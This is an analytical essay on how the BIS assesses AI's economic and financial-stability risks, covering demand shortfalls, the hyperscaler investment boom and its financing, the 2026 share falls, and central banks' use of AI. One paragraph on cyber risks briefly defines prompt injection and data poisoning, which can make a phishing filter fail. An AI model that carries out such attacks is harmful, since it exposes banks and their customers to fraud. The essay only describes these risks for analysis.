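In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas (2026) asked who would buy the extra output if the wage share collapsed, and whether the economy might shrink. He imagined an island where 100 workers catch fish and harvest coconuts and 10 people own the capital. Automation would reduce the island's output only if the owners left productive equipment idle. For that to happen, they would have to want neither more fish and coconuts for themselves nor anything new the equipment could make, and nobody could tax them or lend to the workers. Fornaro and Wolf find that output falls only when monetary policy responds too little or cannot respond, and they stress that they are not predicting a slump. These arguments do not refute Box C, because the BIS's scenario requires growth below 2%, which can occur without output shrinking.

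A more serious objection is that capital owners might spend more than the invented example assumes. If they spent 80 cents of each extra dollar instead of 50, the loss of consumption would fall from $4.50 to $1.50. Evidence on wealth suggests a much weaker response. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) estimates that an extra dollar of share value from AI profits adds about 1.6 cents to consumption. The two figures are not directly comparable, though, because a dollar of share value is not a dollar of annual income.

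Owners can also invest the money they do not spend on consumption. They might build data centres for drug research, rockets or more AI, and the companies that supply these projects would have good reason to keep innovating. If enough innovation pays in this way, the bottleneck disappears, so the slowdown happens only if most new technology still has to earn its money from ordinary households. The BIS does not answer this objection in Box C, because it assumes how far innovation relies on consumers in each scenario.

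New jobs could prevent the loss of spending. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) tested a similar feedback between layoffs and demand in 2,000 simulations with varying assumptions. In the median case, new kinds of work absorbed the displaced workers. In about 14% of the simulations, demand fell short by more than 30%. That percentage depends on the range of assumptions tested, so it is not the probability of such a crisis, but it does show that demand can fall severely even if this happens only under unfavourable combinations of assumptions. Lower prices would also help. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that when AI makes goods cheaper, each dollar buys more, and their measure of the losses leaves this out.

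Public transfers would address the cause directly, because taxing the owners' extra $10 and giving it to the workers would restore the $4.50 of lost consumption. A large enough programme would remove the slowdown as Box C explains it, unless the taxes discouraged innovation. The BIS does not mention such transfers in the box. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a universal basic income would not stop excessive layoffs, because firms would still save just as much by replacing a worker. They recommend a tax on each automated task. That might suit an economy where firms automate too much, but in Box C's later years it would add to the cost of investments that firms are already abandoning.

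Monetary policy is the strongest remedy for the slump Fornaro and Wolf describe, as long as interest rates can still fall. In their example, the real return on bonds starts at only 0.5%, and the central bank eventually cuts its rate to zero and can't go lower. They suggest employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour, which would raise workers' incomes and reduce employers' costs.

The monetary objection is much weaker against Box C. A central bank that cuts its rate in line with r-star can keep spending equal to what the economy can produce, but in the demand bottleneck that capacity grows more slowly because firms have stopped automating.

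## The investment boom, financial stability and central banks' own use of AI

The slowdown from the demand bottleneck in Box C would take decades to arrive. The 2026 chapter also warned that, within a few years, investors might lose confidence in the companies building AI. In 2024, the BIS had instead seen the threat to financial stability in how banks and investors would use AI.

### The risks of using AI

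Cyber attacks came first on the BIS's list in 2024. Generative AI could help criminals imitate a colleague's voice and write convincing phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or running malicious software. AI systems were also new targets. In a prompt injection attack, someone words a request so that a model behaves in ways its makers did not intend. In data poisoning, someone tampers with the data a model is trained on so that, for example, a filter no longer detects phishing emails.

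Banks would also depend on very few suppliers. Building a leading model requires huge upfront spending on data, staff and computing power, but adding more data afterwards costs almost nothing. A company that is ahead attracts more users, who supply more data, which improves its model further. If one of these companies fails or suffers an attack, every bank that relies on its model is affected at the same time.

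The BIS's third concern was herding. Suppose ten funds hold the same bond and use the same model, which gives a sell signal once the price drops by 5%. If it does, all ten try to sell at once and find buyers only at a much lower price. Funds with different models would sell at different times, and some might buy.

The BIS treated AI investment mainly as a source of demand in its 2024 chapter. It noted that worldwide spending on AI had exceeded $150 billion in 2023, but did not discuss what would happen if that spending failed to earn a return.

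### The risks of paying for AI

By June 2026 the five largest hyperscalers (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) were set to spend over $1 trillion on AI-related capital expenditure, or capex, across 2025 and 2026, according to the BIS. The 2023 figure covered all AI spending worldwide, so the comparison, if anything, understates the growth.

The hyperscalers' commitments were growing faster than their earnings and free cash flow, and some had started to borrow. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a BIS Bulletin by Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, had described this shift in January. The authors expected private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks, to play a rapidly increasing role. They thought the risks to the economy and to financial stability "appear moderate", although share prices had run far ahead of debt pricing. Less than six months later, the BIS itself warned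 that the boom could turn into a protracted investment bust.

Part of the BIS's concern was circular financing. Suppose a chip maker buys a $10 billion stake in an AI company, which promises in return to buy $10 billion of chips. The chip maker can count on $10 billion of future sales, though no outside customer has paid for anything. This may work out well if the AI company finds plenty of customers. If it doesn't, the chip maker loses both the sales and the value of its stake. The BIS found that such deals made up a sizeable share of the sector's financing and expected revenue.

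Third parties increasingly build data centres and lease them to hyperscalers on long contracts with exit clauses. If a hyperscaler exits, the builder is left with the debt and no tenant. Companies disclose little about these deals, which makes them hard for outsiders to assess, and the BIS saw a risk that borrowers pledge the same asset to several lenders. Direct lending funds, the main players in private credit, had quadrupled their loans to AI and information technology companies in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios.

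Share prices were also high. Investors were often counting on faster earnings growth than even the successful technology companies had achieved so far. American shares made up about 64% of a leading global index, so a fall in their prices would cause losses for savers in many other countries.

The BIS's account of how disappointing returns could reach the rest of the economy runs roughly as follows:

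1. AI earns less than investors expected. They pull back their financing, and hyperscalers cut their capex.
2. Construction and engineering firms, whose finances are comparatively weak, lose revenue and struggle to repay their debts.
3. Share prices fall. Households feel poorer and spend less. Lenders see a thinner cushion between what companies own and what they owe, so they charge more for credit.
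4. Private credit funds face withdrawals and lend less to small and medium-sized companies. Banks and insurers are exposed to these funds, so the trouble can reach them too.
5. Companies that have nothing to do with AI cannot borrow, and they cut investment and jobs.

Some of this was already happening in a mild form. Private credit funds for retail investors had received so many withdrawal requests that some sold assets to return money they had no contractual duty to return. The price of insuring AI companies' debt against default had risen somewhat.

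The third step is the least certain. Share prices and the cost of corporate borrowing tend to move in opposite directions, but the BIS acknowledged that large, simultaneous falls in the stock and corporate debt markets are rare. It cited the 2008 financial crisis and the panic of March 2020, neither of which began with technology shares. Investors in AI companies could therefore lose a lot of money while most other firms kept borrowing as before.

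### Why companies might overspend

*The AI investment race*, a July 2026 working paper by Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, offers an explanation for the scale of the spending. It assumes that a few companies will take most of the market. The annual report had already used the paper's model in June, and Rungcharoenkitkul also built the model behind Box C.

A simple textbook contest, less elaborate than the paper's model, shows how this leads to overspending. Five firms compete for a market worth $1,000 billion, and:

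chance of winning = own spending ÷ total spending by all firms

If each firm spends $80 billion, each has a one-in-five chance of winning and an expected profit of $120 billion (a fifth of $1,000 billion, minus $80 billion). If one firm alone doubles its spending to $160 billion, its chance rises to one in three and its expected profit to about $173 billion. The other four have the same incentive to spend more. Spending stops rising only when all five firms spend $160 billion. Each then has a one-in-five chance again, but its expected profit has fallen to $40 billion, and the firms have spent an extra $400 billion between them.

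In this example the prize stays the same however much the firms spend. Real data centres also produce something useful, so some investment is worthwhile. On what it calls a conservative baseline, the paper estimates that the race pushes investment to about 1.5 times the level that would be best for society. At that ratio, about $330 billion of $1 trillion in capex would be excessive.

The ratio rises to around three where demand is less elastic, meaning that customers buy little more when the price falls. This is probably because new capacity then mostly pushes prices down. If computing power becomes 10% cheaper and customers use only 5% more of it, the industry's revenue falls by about 5.5%, so a company that builds more gains mainly at its rivals' expense.

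Debt worsens the damage when the investment race ends. AI hardware is specialised, so a company that has to sell its chips in a bust must look for buyers among other AI companies, which are probably short of money too. If a firm buys $10 billion of chips and their resale value drops to $5 billion, selling them would raise enough to repay a $3 billion loan but not a $6 billion one. The paper also finds that the rush to commit money early to gain a head start makes a bust more likely, and that one firm's failure can spread to others through their stakes in each other.

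Rungcharoenkitkul calibrated the model to company accounts and disclosed deals, which show how much companies have spent and borrowed but are much weaker evidence of how useful AI will be. If AI benefits users more than the calibration allows, the best level of investment is higher and the same spending is less excessive. The result depends just as much on how many companies are assumed to succeed. If six or seven can each run a profitable AI business, a company can come fourth and still make money, so there is less reason to race. The BIS wrote only that the race "may be partly driven" by the belief that a few players will dominate.

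For the annual report, the BIS used the model to compare two outcomes. In one, AI brings in the full expected revenue. In the other, its productivity is 50% lower, some partnerships dissolve and indebted firms sell assets at fire-sale prices. The sector's surplus (revenue minus capex and debt service) shrinks as companies commit more capex, and could become negative in bad scenarios. The BIS did not say how likely the 50% shortfall is.

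### Canals, railways and the dotcom boom

The BIS compared AI with four earlier booms: American canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the late 1920s and the dotcom boom of the late 1990s. Each began with a real technological breakthrough, attracted more money than commercial returns could justify, and ended with a fall in investment and a recession. AI could therefore work well and still lose money for many of the people who financed it. Central Banking's *Race for investment could turn AI boom into bust* reported that, according to Rungcharoenkitkul's research, the AI race was on track to surpass earlier booms that ended in sharp corrections.

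All four examples in the BIS's graph ended badly, so they cannot show how often investment booms do. Four busts would be a much worse record out of five large technology booms in modern history than out of forty, but the graph would look the same in either case. Rungcharoenkitkul's model is not fully separate evidence, because the BIS also used the history of technology booms to calibrate it.

The graph shows how much investment grew from the year before each boom took off, but it measures something different each time:

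| Boom | What the BIS measured | Starting year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canals | US spending on canal construction | 1835 |
| Railways | Real investment in Great Britain | 1843 |
| 1920s | US private investment in fixed assets | 1921 |
| Dotcom | US private investment in information processing equipment and software | 1995 |
| AI | Capex of AI hyperscalers | 2023 |

The 1920s figure covers everything American businesses and households built, including houses and factories, while the AI figure covers a handful of companies at the centre of the boom. So the AI line would probably be steeper even if the two booms were equally extreme.

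The recessions also differed greatly. The one after the dotcom boom was short and mild, whereas the 1920s ended in the Great Depression, which had many causes besides electrification. The comparison with railways also overstates what would remain after an AI bust, because railways carried passengers for generations after their first investors had lost money, while an AI chip may be out of date within a few years.

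Canals and railways were real technologies too, so the parallel is still useful against the common argument that a boom must be safe because the technology is real.

### The share falls of autumn 2026

Shares in AI companies began to fall within months of the BIS's warning, for several reasons. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq, an American share index with many technology companies, slipped on 14 September after AI executives called for slower development. At the end of October, the cause was company results. *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (Lang and Uberti, 2026) reported that Alphabet lost 13% in a day after growth in search advertising slowed, partly because of its own AI search, and that Amazon's free cash flow plunged.

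The largest fall came on 5 November, when the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $2 trillion in value during trading, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). The chip maker Nvidia was down 9%, and CoreWeave, a smaller company that rents out computing power, was down 12%. Investors feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would delay data centres, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put about 30% of the American capacity expected in 2028 at risk. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, also linked the fall to voters' rejection of data centres. Higher interest rates and doubts about returns had already weakened confidence. Reuters reported that the day's losses put the Nasdaq Composite on course to finish about 10% below its record of 6 October.

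These events support part of the BIS's account. Share prices were as vulnerable as it had said, and the pressure was greatest on companies that depend on outside funding. CoreWeave and its competitor Nebius had lost half their value or more since 6 October, while Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft fell by only 2 to 2.5% on 5 November. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record. The BIS's graph of such costs would not have shown this, because it averages 14 companies with solid credit ratings that do not include CoreWeave.

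The falls in share prices do not show that AI has proved unprofitable. Amazon's cash flow is relevant evidence, but an election result is not evidence of what a data centre can earn. Limits on construction might even help the owners of existing data centres by reducing competition, and in Rungcharoenkitkul's model the industry would be better off building less. A fall in share prices is also only one part of the BIS's chain of events. Stronger confirmation would be hyperscalers cutting their capex, suppliers defaulting and companies outside AI finding it harder to borrow.

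The timing doesn't prove much either, because the BIS gave no date or probability. In mid-November, other officials were still warning of a larger fall. Boris Vujcic, vice-president of the European Central Bank, said that a reassessment of AI could trigger a sudden repricing (The Brussels Times, *European Central Bank warns rush toward AI could prove costly for investors*, 2026). He pointed out that euro area investment funds had bought more AI-related shares and debt, and that households now kept more of their savings in such funds.

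### Central banks as users of AI

In September 2026 Hernández de Cos said that AI leaves the duties and goals of monetary policy unchanged but makes the state of the economy harder to judge, according to the Chinese news report *AI投资狂飙之际 BIS发出警告* (Eastmoney, 2026). In 2024 the BIS had hoped that AI would make the economy easier to judge, and it saw an "urgent need for central banks to raise their game", both in understanding AI and in using it.

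One promising use was nowcasting, or estimating the current state of the economy before official figures arrive. Statistics on output come out weeks after the period they describe, but company reports, job advertisements and card payments are available much sooner. The BIS gave the example of an index of supply problems based on the Beige Book, the Federal Reserve's collection of reports from businesses in its 12 districts. A program picks out the sentences about supply chains, a second step scores how positive or negative each one is, and the average score gives an early sign of pressure on prices. Older methods needed a specially trained model for each such task, so the versatility that Shin had praised would help here.

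The BIS was less hopeful about predicting financial crises. They are rare and each is different, so a model has few examples to learn from. Artificial data are unlikely to fill the gap, because whoever generates them must already know how crises arise.

Project Aurora, run by the BIS's Innovation Hub, tested how well AI could detect money laundering. The project created artificial payment data with simulated launderers, trained several models on known cases and tested them on new data. It did this with each bank's data kept separate, then pooled within one country and then pooled across borders. The models did better than the fixed rules most countries use, such as flagging every payment above a certain amount. They were particularly effective with pooled data, and the best were graph neural networks, which learn from the pattern of who pays whom.

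Pooling banks' data can reveal laundering that each bank would miss on its own. If a criminal moves $900,000 in 100 payments of $9,000 through five banks, each bank may see 20 ordinary transfers, but someone with all the data can see that the money ends up in the same account. Aurora's results are less informative about how many real criminals AI would catch. Every criminal payment in Aurora's data was labelled, whereas real banks know only about the launderers who have been caught. Real launderers also change their methods once they learn what banks are looking for.

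Central banks also had to decide whether to buy AI models or develop their own. Buying is often cheaper, at least at first, but the central bank then knows less about how the model works and depends on the same few suppliers as the banks it supervises. Developing a model in-house requires computing power and AI specialists, whose private-sector salaries public institutions often can't match.

In response, the BIS suggested that central banks buy data together, share their code, and share models that one of them had adapted to central banking. They could share these models without sharing confidential data. This cooperation would help smaller central banks most. But if many central banks use the same model to forecast inflation, they may all make the same mistake at the same time, a risk the BIS had described for private investors.

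In October 2026 the BIS published *AI readiness in central banks* (Cova, 2026), a report on its members' progress with AI. Its abstract describes central banks' significant interest in AI and its "potential to support a wide range of their activities", which is close to the BIS's language in 2024.

The 2026 chapter has little about central banks' own tools and more about what supervisors should know. The BIS wants them to see more clearly how financial firms use AI, so they can spot herding and algorithms that collude on prices. Britain already collects some of this information. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents its fourth survey of the industry, carried out with the Financial Conduct Authority. A survey can show how many firms use AI, but to detect herding, supervisors would also need to know which firms rely on the same model and hold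 the same assets.

The BIS's concern about cyber security had moved from better phishing emails to frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, which can find and exploit software flaws on a large scale. The BIS wants security requirements to take account of these models and of the financial system's reliance on a few technology providers. These aims can conflict, because a bank becomes more dependent on one of the few companies that make frontier models if it uses one to find its own flaws before an attacker does, as BIS staff recommended in July 2026.
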